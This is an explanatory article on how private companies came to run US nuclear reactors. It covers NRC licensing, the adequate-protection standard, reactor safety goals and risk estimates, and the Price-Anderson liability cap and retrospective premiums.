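# Nuclear licences, liability caps and the right of private companies to impose catastrophic risk

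## How did private companies come to run nuclear reactors?

Private companies run most of the nuclear reactors that generate electricity in the United States. Each reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. A licence is revocable permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, subject to conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), the United States has 94 licensed reactors, more than any other country, at 54 sites, and they supply about 20% of its electricity.

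Unlike most businesses that need a licence, nuclear power carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a small chance of harm so large that the party causing it could not compensate everyone hurt. Congress knew this when it opened the field to private firms in 1954. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what those firms owe the public after an accident.

### From state monopoly to licence

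Companies worked on reactors from the beginning, as government contractors. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors, traces this arrangement to the wartime bomb project. The Army recruited industrial firms to build and operate its plants. Because no insurer would cover the work, the Army often gave the firms an indemnity, a promise to pay damages they might owe to others.

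The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and kept reactors and their fuel under government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors and run them under AEC licences, although the government kept title to the enriched uranium and plutonium inside. The government had promised to protect its wartime contractors against claims, but the 1954 Act required licensees to hold the government harmless for any damage that the nuclear material caused.

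President Eisenhower wanted minimal regulation, and the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners in 1955 that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". Officials took this approach when they drafted the rules for the people at the controls. According to the NRC's history of the period, they copied the licensing of airline pilots. They would test a reactor operator's competence and health but let the company judge whether he was reliable. They reasoned that the company would choose carefully because it had so much money in the plant.

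### What an accident does beyond the fence

Splitting uranium atoms releases the heat that a power station turns into electricity. It also leaves fission products, the radioactive fragments of the split atoms, which build up in the fuel while the reactor runs. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fragments keep giving off heat. If cooling fails, that heat can melt the fuel. Molten fuel can melt through the steel vessel around it, or react with the coolant or the air and blow open the containment, the sealed building that houses the reactor.

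Gas and fine particles then drift with the wind. People downwind receive radiation from the passing cloud, from dust on the ground, and from what they breathe, eat and drink. A very large dose kills within weeks, while a smaller one raises the chance of cancer years later. Doctors usually cannot tell which of those cancers the accident caused. Many other people never fall ill but lose the use of their homes and land. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan forced people out of areas as far as 30 miles from the plant, according to the Congressional Research Service.

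In May 1956 Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, gave Congress estimates of the harm a reactor accident could do. If all the fission products escaped from a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat, in a district with 200 to 500 people per square mile, 20 to 50 people might die, and 300 to 500 might receive possibly damaging doses even if they left fairly promptly. For reactors producing millions of kilowatts of heat, the size of today's large plants, harmful doses could reach ten to fifty miles. If just 1% of the fission products escaped from a reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat, farmers might have to abandon the crops on one to five square miles, and 50 to 100 acres might stay unusable for about two years without thorough decontamination. Libby stressed that wind, rain and terrain could change all of these numbers, and that they were theoretical, since almost no reactor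 had yet failed.

### Why companies and insurers held back

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, raised the problem of liability while Congress was still writing the 1954 Act. He said that damage from one accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurer, and called the problem "bigger than any that business has ever had to face". Congress passed the Act without addressing the problem. It had no research on insurance, and no private reactor would start up for years.

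In 1955 ten insurance executives with security clearances studied the Atomic Energy Commission's records and visited its plants. They concluded that the potential catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything then known in industry. They worried most about claims from people outside the plant boundary. Even several of the largest insurers together could not carry the risk, so insurers organised pools in which many companies each put up a share. By May 1956 these pools expected to offer $60 million to $65 million of combined property and liability cover for each site. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

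The utilities said that this was not enough. Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, told Congress in 1955 that his company was large enough to go ahead anyway. In March 1956 he told a closed seminar that it would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities would not even begin construction. Smaller public utilities hesitated too. According to the NRC's history, the AEC offered to finance and own the reactors at plants run by towns and cooperatives, but after more than a year of talks there was still no agreement because the utilities were reluctant to take on the financial risk.

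Suppliers also worried that the victims of an accident might sue the maker of a faulty pump as well as the utility that bought it. In May 1956, Charles Weaver, a vice president of the reactor builder Westinghouse, testified about the indemnities in his company's naval contracts. Brown reports that these indemnities depended on the government having funds available and did not cover Westinghouse's suppliers or liabilities that arose after the work was done.

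Some of this was surely bargaining, since the witnesses who pleaded for government cover stood to gain from it. Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, remarked that firms which had campaigned for private atomic power were now dipping a toe in the water and finding it cold. In January 1956, a panel that Congress had appointed to study the industry's growth reported that a lack of insurance could not delay any substantial project for at least two or three years. It called federal insurance a threat to private enterprise, to be used only as a last resort.

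The insurers' conduct is better evidence, because they were turning away business. But the limit on their cover reflected how much capital they could pool, and the lack of an accident record to base prices on, at least as much as a judgement that reactors were dangerous. People still claim that liability alone kept firms out. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, issued *Position Statement #54* in 2024 in support of the Price-Anderson Act. It argued that many suppliers would probably have stayed away without some limit on what they could owe, though nobody can test this now.

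### What Congress decided in 1957

Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had once run an insurance agency, sponsored the Price-Anderson bill. It combined a government indemnity with a liability cap, which is a legal limit on the total that injured people can recover for one accident. For example, if a swimming pool bursts and floods a street, a $50,000 cap on the owner's liability means that all the neighbours together can collect no more than $50,000.

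The AEC's staff had wanted an indemnity with no ceiling. They argued that nobody could estimate how bad the worst accident would be, so any figure would be arbitrary and might not fully compensate victims. Anderson thought that Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. His committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested that the government promise up to $500 million, a figure he chose because it was halfway between zero and a billion. With the $60 million then available from private insurers, the limit came to $560 million.

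Libby's testimony made that limit look generous. He put the property damage from his 100,000-kilowatt reactor at $50 million to $200 million, and Anderson asked him why, in that case, the AEC could not accept a ceiling. Four weeks later the AEC wrote to clarify that Libby had been counting kilowatts of heat, and a plant produces several of those for each kilowatt of electricity. For a plant generating 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the size Commonwealth Edison was planning at Dresden, Illinois, a complete release could cost between $180 million and $900 million. The committee kept its limit, which was now below the AEC's upper estimate for a reactor already on order.

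The Price-Anderson bill then stalled because of a dispute over another bill. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee had proposed that the AEC build and operate a series of prototype reactors alongside the private programme. The Senate passed their bill, but in July 1956 the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191, and Eisenhower said privately that he would have vetoed it. The Democratic leaders, who had treated the two bills as a package, did not bring Price-Anderson to a vote that year.

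Anderson used the delay to ask the AEC for a fuller study of what a runaway reactor could do. The study, WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. Later writers usually give its worst case as about 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. That estimate supported the industry's case, since no utility could have paid such a sum. It also counted against the proposed remedy, because $560 million would have covered 8% of the property damage and left nothing to compensate for the deaths.

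Congress passed the Act anyway, and it took effect on 2 September 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the NRC's report to Congress, gives the law two objectives: to ensure that money would be available for victims, and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was deterring private firms. Brown points out that Congress also recognised in 1957 that it could vote more money if claims from an accident exceeded the limit, though it had no duty to do so. Congress has since changed the scheme many times, and in 2024 it extended the government's authority to grant indemnities to the end of 2065.

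### One agency becomes two

The Act gave the AEC another job when it already had too many. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the NRC's history of its origins, describes the AEC as the body primarily responsible until 1975 for protecting the public from civilian nuclear hazards. It was also supposed to get a reactor industry started. Arthur Murphy, a lawyer who studied the insurance question for an industry group in 1956, called the agency "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator" all at once.

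The conflict became public that summer, when the AEC approved construction of an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A year earlier, the agency's outside safety advisers had warned that the company's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally", and important tests were still to come. Anderson began to ask whether one agency should both promote and license reactors.

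The AEC's officials replied that good engineers would not want to work for an agency that only regulated, and that regulators cut off from the government's laboratories would know less about reactors. A 1957 congressional staff study largely accepted this argument for the time being, but suggested that it would weaken once atomic power became a commercial business.

In 1974 Congress agreed to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, so that the officials who judge a reactor's safety would have no duty to help the industry grow. The Energy Reorganization Act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave research and development to another agency, whose work passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The companies kept their reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act remained in force.

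### Who holds the licences now

Today's operators, the companies and public bodies that hold reactor licences and run the plants, earn money in different ways. Some, such as Duke Energy in the Carolinas, are regulated utilities. A state commission sets their prices and normally lets them recover approved costs from customers. Others, such as Constellation, sell much of their electricity into competitive wholesale markets, without a regulator's assurance that they will recover their costs. The largest public operator is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation owned by the federal government.

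The market matters a good deal to the second group. Thirteen reactors closed for good between 2013 and April 2022, and the Congressional Research Service attributes seven of those closures to failure to compete in regional wholesale markets. Three more followed agreements with state regulators, and three resulted from expensive repairs. State governments have since acted to keep 20 others open, and Congress has added tax credits, so the public may help pay for private reactors as well as permit them.

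All these operators answer to the same federal regulator. A federal corporation and a company with shareholders need the same kind of licence to run the same kind of reactor, and people living nearby face the same kind of accident.

### Whose risk is it?

While Congress debated the Price-Anderson bill, people disagreed about what the public was taking on. Willis Gale, chairman of Commonwealth Edison, reasoned that competitive atomic power would benefit everybody and asked, "why not have the risk shared by all the people through the Federal Government?" Holifield, dissenting from his own committee, told his colleagues that voting for the bill meant being "willing to take the gamble" with the lives of people in nearby cities. He wanted the first reactors built on isolated government land, with the government directly responsible. Gale was talking mainly about money and Holifield about lives,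 but both treated the risk as one the public would share. The 1954 Act, by contrast, had left licensees responsible for the damage.

Three more terms help to separate these positions. Delegation is a state's transfer of one of its powers to another body, which then acts on the state's behalf, as when a town hires a firm to write parking tickets. Authority is the right to make decisions that others must accept, such as a referee's right to make calls that stand even when the players think them wrong. Legitimacy is the moral standing to make or carry out a decision that binds or endangers people who did not each agree to it. Flat-owners billed for a new roof have a much stronger complaint if one neighbour ordered it alone than if they lost a properly held vote on it.

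When a licensed company exposes its neighbours to a small chance of catastrophe, does the public's permission make the company's risk-taking the public's own act? A reactor licence may be like a driving licence on a larger scale, letting the holder act for its own reasons and not on the state's behalf. But Congress chose to have a private reactor industry, wrote the conditions for it, and limited what its victims could recover, which looks more like a public decision to run the risk.

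## How much risk does a reactor licence permit?

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a reactor will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety before allowing it to run. Congress never defined that phrase numerically. The NRC later set numerical goals for how much risk a plant may add for people living nearby, but it uses them to judge its own rules, not as licence conditions.

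### From application to renewal

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the NRC a description of the site, the design and its own technical and financial qualifications. The most important part of the application is a safety analysis. The company's engineers list things that could go wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe or the loss of outside power, and calculate whether the safety equipment would keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material inside. NRC staff check this work, question the company about it and publish their own evaluation.

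The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts independent of the staff, also reviews the application and reports in public. This committee doubted the Lake Erie reactor. It can criticise a design, but the NRC makes the decision. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing, within limits.

On the traditional route, a company receives a construction permit, builds the plant, completes the safety analysis and applies for an operating licence. Years can pass between the permit and the licence. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar 2 received its operating licence in October 2015, after a two-decade halt in construction, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026 the NRC approved a construction permit for a 345-megawatt TerraPower-designed reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, but the company needs an operating licence to run it.

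An operating licence sets detailed conditions, such as which pumps must be working and how soon operators must shut the reactor down if one is not. NRC inspectors work at each plant full time, and the agency can fine a company, order a shutdown or revoke the licence.

The first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. To get an extension, the company must show that it can manage the ageing of the plant's long-lived parts. The NRC does not fully reconsider whether the reactor should be there.

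### Building before the safety case is complete

The two-step route allows a company to start building before anyone has fully shown that the reactor will be safe. The Supreme Court considered this problem in a case about the Lake Erie project. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company received a provisional permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. Three labour unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members. The AEC held long hearings and kept the permit in force, but an appeals court set it aside.

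In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit, holding that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. Before construction, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at this site without undue risk. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The Court also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city.

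The unions had argued that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after a company had spent heavily on the plant. The Court replied that the law barred the AEC from considering that investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. This is a sound answer about what reasons officials may give, but it is less convincing about how they will behave, since a finished plant gives many people an interest in running it, including customers who may be paying for it.

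TerraPower is in much the same position today. Its Wyoming reactor is also a fast reactor, cooled by liquid sodium, and it still needs an operating licence.

### Three routes to a licence

Companies can now choose among three sets of NRC rules, each named after its place in the federal code.

| Route | Created | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | 1956 | A construction permit first, then an operating licence once the plant is nearly complete |
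| Part 52 | 1989 | One combined licence, with checks before the company loads fuel |
| Part 53 | 2026 | An optional set of rules for any type of reactor, relying more on analysis of each design's risks |

Part 52 deals with the problem the unions raised. The NRC settles the main safety questions before construction and attaches a list of inspections and tests to the combined licence. When the plant is complete, the agency checks that the company has built what it promised. The two newest US reactors, in Georgia, were licensed this way. Neighbours get a full safety finding before the company has spent most of its money, and the company is less likely to build a plant it can never run. But the NRC has to judge a design that may exist only in drawings, and a company that changes the design during construction may need the agency's approval.

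Parts 50 and 52 mainly suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many newer designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal, and some are much smaller. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any technology. The NRC approved those rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, and they took effect on 29 April.

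Part 53 is less prescriptive than the older rules, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Under a performance-based rule, the NRC sets the result that a plant must achieve and lets the designer propose how to achieve it, instead of requiring, for example, a particular kind of emergency pump. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The agency adopted Part 53 while under political pressure to license reactors faster. Under all three licensing routes, the NRC must still find that a plant gives adequate protection.

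### What counts as adequate protection

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that Congress left the agency to decide what "adequate protection" means in practice. The NRC normally presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the rules, but it can order the company to do more if new information reveals a hazard that the rules missed. In 1990 the commissioners declined to write a general definition, calling adequate protection a "case by case finding" about a particular plant on a particular site.

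Many of those rules date from a time when nobody could calculate the odds of a meltdown. Engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and designed several layers of protection so that one would hold if another failed. This approach, which the NRC calls defence in depth, can make a plant very safe, but it does not measure the remaining danger. No method for doing that existed until 1975, so the AEC had been licensing reactors without knowing how much risk it was accepting.

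A court had to decide whether cost could affect the standard in a dispute over older plants. As engineers find ways to make reactors safer, the NRC sometimes orders changes, which it calls backfits, to plants that already have permits or licences. In 1985 it adopted a rule that generally allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the NRC to consider cost when ordering a backfit.

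In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but struck down the rule. The judges found two tiers of safety in the Act. The NRC must first decide what adequate protection requires, without considering cost, and impose it on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". It may then require further improvements, taking cost into account. The 1985 rule was unlawful because it let cost influence what counted as adequate protection.

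Suppose engineers discover that a flood could disable all of a plant's emergency pumps. If the NRC decides that adequate protection requires a flood wall, the company must build one or provide equivalent protection, even if this makes the plant unprofitable. If the NRC decides that the plant is already adequately safe, it can order the wall only if the wall passes the cost-benefit test.

That test requires the NRC to put a dollar value on avoiding radiation exposure. In 1983 it adopted, for trial use, a figure of $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person. A change likely to spare 2,000 people one rem each would therefore have justified spending up to $2 million.

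The court's ruling prevents the NRC from openly accepting less than adequate protection to save money. But the NRC also decides what is adequate, and the judges said that adequate protection would almost certainly not mean zero risk. An agency worried about the price of flood walls could put them in the second tier without mentioning cost. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the majority's long discussion of the first tier because the two sides did not disagree about it. The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

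The ruling also means that a company cannot make up for inadequate protection by promising cheap power. The D.C. Circuit approved a 1973 decision in which the AEC had refused to weigh a plant's usefulness against its danger. The AEC reasoned that people's need for electricity does not make a reactor safer.

### How engineers estimate the odds

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident. They start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a failure of the electricity grid. They list the equipment and human actions that should then keep the reactor safe, estimate how often each would fail, and work out the outcome of every combination of successes and failures. The AEC began the first full study of this kind for American power reactors, and the NRC published it in 1975.

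For example, suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators will fail together one time in 2,500 (50 × 50), so the plant will lose all power once in 50,000 years (20 × 2,500). Now suppose the generators share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel stops them both one time in 500. That fault alone would cut off all power once in 10,000 years (20 × 500), so analysts who overlooked it would greatly underestimate the risk.

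A full study adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to estimate how often the reactor core would be seriously damaged. Analysts can then estimate how often radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm under different wind conditions and evacuation scenarios. Each stage adds uncertainty, because severe accidents are rare and some of the physics is poorly understood.

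The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. In 1987 its advisory committee pointed out that the methods for estimating risk dealt mainly with a plant's design and took little account of how well the company ran it. A badly managed plant could therefore get nearly the same score as a well-managed one with the same equipment.

The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the calculated risks of nearly identical plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, in Tennessee, have the same Westinghouse design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised this to twice as likely. Such a large revision suggests that small differences between plants' scores mean little. The group also argued that a backup shutdown system at General Electric plants had performed much worse in practice than the assessments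 assumed. Because a critic picked these examples, they cannot show how large the typical error is.

The advisory committee accepted many of these weaknesses and still recommended the method. It argued that regulators had always had to judge unlikely accidents, and would do so more consistently with estimates. The argument is persuasive when engineers use the method to find a plant's weak points. In the generator example, discovering the shared tank is useful even if the figure of one in 500 is wrong. Claiming that the whole plant is safe enough because its total estimated risk falls below a threshold requires much more confidence in the numbers.

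In 1990 the commissioners thought the uncertainties were too large to use such totals as licensing standards. Part 53 gives risk analysis a larger role in deciding what a new reactor needs. Analysts have had decades to improve their methods since 1990, but they have much less experience of how the newest designs fail.

### The 1986 safety goals

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The agency spent several years on drafts and workshops, then published its safety goals in August 1986. Broadly, under these goals, people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity.

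Two numerical objectives support the goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 turns these percentages into yearly risks. The limit is 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. If 100,000 people lived within ten miles, a plant exactly at the cancer limit would cause one death every five years on average. But there would probably be none for a very long time, and then perhaps many from a single accident.

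The commissioners said that 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. They added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The NRC intended to use the goals to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough. A company still had to comply with those rules even if its reactor easily met the goals.

Drafts from 1982 and 1983 had also said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The commissioners dropped that figure from the 1986 statement. In June 1990 they brought it back, this time for core damage, as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. The commissioners applauded manufacturers for setting themselves a target ten times stricter for new designs, but would not make that a requirement.

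### What the benchmark means for 94 reactors

If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a core damage accident each year, the United States' 94 reactors would together average 0.0094 accidents a year (94 ÷ 10,000), or one about every 106 years. At a tenth of that benchmark risk, they would average one about every 1,060 years.

These are averages, and an accident could happen at any time. Over 40 years, the length of a first licence, 94 reactors at the benchmark would have about a 31% chance of at least one core damage accident. At a tenth of the benchmark the chance would be about 4%. Both calculations assume that every reactor has the same risk and that one accident does not make another more likely.

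Most plants probably do better than the benchmark. In 1990 the commissioners noted that existing plants were well within the health objectives in a sample of risk studies, and estimates for newer designs are lower by a factor of ten or more. Core damage also does not always harm people outside the plant, because the containment may hold. If the containment failed in one out of ten core damage accidents, a fleet at the benchmark would have a large release about once every 1,060 years.

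In 1981, before the NRC settled on its goals, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade association, proposed the same limit of one in 10,000. It chose the limit so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. The industry therefore accepted that an American reactor might melt down.

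The total also grows with the number of reactors. If companies added 12 reactors, each at the benchmark, the average interval would fall from 106 years to 94. But the NRC licenses plants one at a time, and none of its numerical goals limits their combined risk.

### A limit on each neighbour's risk

The safety goals also do not limit how bad a single accident may be. Suppose that 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. An accident that happens once in 5,000 years and gives 1% of them a fatal cancer would kill 1,000 people. One that happens once in 50,000 years and gives 10% of them a fatal cancer would kill 10,000. Either accident adds 2 in a million to each person's yearly risk of fatal cancer, so a plant with either risk would just meet the cancer objective.

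The objective does not vary with population either. A plant with a million people within ten miles is allowed to expose each of them to the same risk as a plant with 10,000, although the expected number of deaths is a hundred times higher. The advisory committee said in 1985 that the cancer objective limited individual risk rather than risk to society, because it did not depend on how many people an accident affected. Under a separate policy, the NRC encourages companies to build away from large populations.

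In 1980 the committee had proposed stricter goals. These would have set numerical limits on the total number of deaths expected from a plant, and given slightly more weight to accidents with many early deaths than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. The 1986 goals include neither the limits nor the weighting. Someone deciding whether to live near a reactor may care only about their own risk, but a government also has reason to care about how many people an accident could kill, because thousands of deaths in one disaster can overwhelm hospitals and empty a region, while the same deaths spread over centuries would not.

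In its 1986 statement, the NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it never defined "large". Staff worked on a definition until 1993. They found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be far stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them give up. The agency later adopted guidelines for how often material might escape before people nearby could leave. These also limit how often an accident may happen, but not how large it may be.

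The goals also don't cover the loss of land and homes. In 1997 NRC staff pointed to the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine as evidence that contaminated land could be a major harm to society. Three years later they advised against a numerical goal because their methods for predicting such damage were too weak. After the Fukushima accident, most of the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore broader changes. In March 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection. The NRC can count the cost of abandoning a town when it considers an extra safety measure, but it has set no limit on the probability that a plant will cause such a loss.

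## Who pays if a licensed reactor has an accident?

If a large American reactor contaminates the land around it, the operator's insurers pay the first $500 million of the public's claims. The owners of all the country's large reactors then share the next $15.8 billion, whoever was at fault. Above a total of about $16.3 billion, no company owes the victims anything, and any further compensation depends on Congress.

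### Insurance first, then a levy on every reactor

The Price-Anderson Act requires the operator of any reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The amount is now $500 million per site, so a plant with three reactors has the same cover as a plant with one. One pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, issues all these policies. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

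For damage above $500 million, Congress made the operators insure one another. Operators owe a retrospective premium on each of their large reactors, due only after an accident somewhere in the fleet, of up to $158.0 million per reactor per accident. The scheme covers 95 reactors: the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1 in California, which no longer runs.

If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and reactor operators would pay the other $1.5 billion, split equally across the 95 reactors at about $15.8 million each. A company with 20 reactors would pay about $316 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's, which is relevant to whether the scheme makes operators less careful.

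If claims and approved legal costs exceed the fund, the operators owe a surcharge of up to 5%, raising the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion without the surcharge and $16.3 billion with it. The underlying amounts were still in force on 13 August 2026, according to *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. The NRC last raised the premiums for inflation in 2023. The law cited in its *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) requires it to do so at least once every five years, so the next increase is due by August 2028.

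Operators might be unable to pay what they have promised after a disaster, so each year they must show the NRC that they could find the money, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing enough spare cash. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay in its place, take a legal claim over its property and eventually end its licence.

The size of the fund depends on the number of reactors, not on how much damage one of them could cause. If 12 reactors closed and left the pool, victims of an accident at any of the others could collect about $2 billion less.

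### What a $100 billion accident would leave unpaid

| Who pays | Share of a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of the 95 reactors, through retrospective premiums | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $83.7 billion |

If Congress did nothing and a court divided the fund evenly, victims would receive about 16 cents for each dollar they lost. A family whose $400,000 house became uninhabitable would get about $65,000.

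An accident on this scale is unlikely but plausible. Some evidence comes from a draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, attached to the *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021) that records edits by the agency's chairman, Christopher Hanson. NRC staff identified the accident with the highest off-site cost in each of the risk studies that operators had submitted when renewing their licences. Those costs ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The fund would cover all of the lowest but less than a third of the highest.

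Fukushima cost more than any of them. The draft puts the damage at over $200 billion, apparently including plant cleanup, while the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Japan does not limit an operator's liability, but its government still had to provide money.

Three reactors released radioactive material at Fukushima. The Congressional Research Service calculates that operators would be liable for $47.8 billion after a similar disaster in the United States, counting the retrospective premiums once for each reactor. But the Act sets its limit for "a single nuclear incident". If a court decided that a flood damaging three neighbouring reactors was a single incident, the limit would presumably remain $16.3 billion.

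Victims might also have to wait for compensation. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident, so the whole fleet would contribute at most $2.3 billion a year. At that rate, operators would need seven annual payments to cover the full premium and surcharge, with the first six totalling $148.3 million per reactor. Congress set an annual limit because a sudden bill could ruin some operators. In its draft, the NRC estimated that the companies it studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle to pay more.

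Congress also provided a way to pay claims sooner. If a year's premiums don't cover that year's valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for the difference or borrow it from the Treasury, then repay it with interest from later premiums. Both routes need congressional approval, so victims could have to wait for Congress to act even while the fund still had premiums to collect.

### What Congress has promised

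Under the version of the Act published as OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, if damage exceeds the liability limit, Congress "will thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public for all public liability claims".

After an accident, the NRC surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for paying it in full. The Senate has limited its own debate on a plan to ten hours. Congress may also tax reactor operators to pay for the plan, so the industry could have to pay more than the $16.3 billion cap.

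None of this commits Congress to a sum of money. One Congress cannot oblige a later one to vote for a payment, and the words "determined to be necessary" leave the decision to the politicians in office after the accident. In its summary for the public, the NRC describes the commitment more cautiously than the statute does, writing that Congress is "committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required".

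Congress would probably pay something, because abandoning thousands of families after a famous disaster would be very unpopular. But families waiting for a relief bill could only lobby for the money, because without a legal claim they couldn't go to court if it didn't arrive. The relief might cover everything they lost, but the amount would depend on the federal budget and on how much attention the accident was still receiving.

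### How the cap outlasted the indemnity

In 1957, Price-Anderson could fairly be described as a government insurance scheme for nuclear power. People still often describe it that way, but for large reactors the description is now mostly wrong.

A cap limits how much victims can collect, while an indemnity determines who supplies part of that money. Suppose a swimming pool bursts and the owner's liability to his neighbours is capped at $50,000. If his insurer covers $10,000 and the town has promised to pay the other $40,000, the town has given him an indemnity. If the town later withdrew its promise and made all the local pool owners together put up the $40,000, the indemnity would be gone, but the neighbours still could not collect more than $50,000.

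Congress did much the same with reactors. In 1965 it decided to reduce the government's original promise of $500 million by a dollar for each extra dollar of private insurance, leaving the $560 million limit unchanged. In 1975 it created retrospective premiums, then set at $5 million per reactor, and used them to replace more of the federal money.

The government's share reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. By then insurers offered $160 million of cover and reactor operators could be charged another $400 million, at $5 million per reactor, which brought the total to $560 million. After that, each new reactor raised the limit by $5 million.

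Congress raised the premium to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since brought it to $158.0 million. The fund has also grown in real terms. According to the NRC's draft, the original $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 money.

Under the statute, the NRC can indemnify a licensee only where it requires less than $560 million of financial protection, and every large reactor must now have far more. The Congressional Research Service still describes the NRC as indemnifying its licensees against awards above the limit, but the statute doesn't support this for large reactors. The government has not agreed to pay victims for damage above $16.3 billion, and the operator is safe above that limit because they have no right to collect.

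The government still gives the scheme limited backing. It guarantees the premiums of operators that fail to pay and advances money when premiums come in too slowly, and it expects to be repaid. Critics nevertheless call the cap a subsidy, because it spares operators from having to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a dependable fund at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, since the cap costs the Treasury nothing until the damage from an accident exceeds it.

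### Small reactors still have a federal layer

Operators of reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity do not owe retrospective premiums. They buy less insurance, and the government indemnifies them above that amount, much as it did for all operators in 1957.

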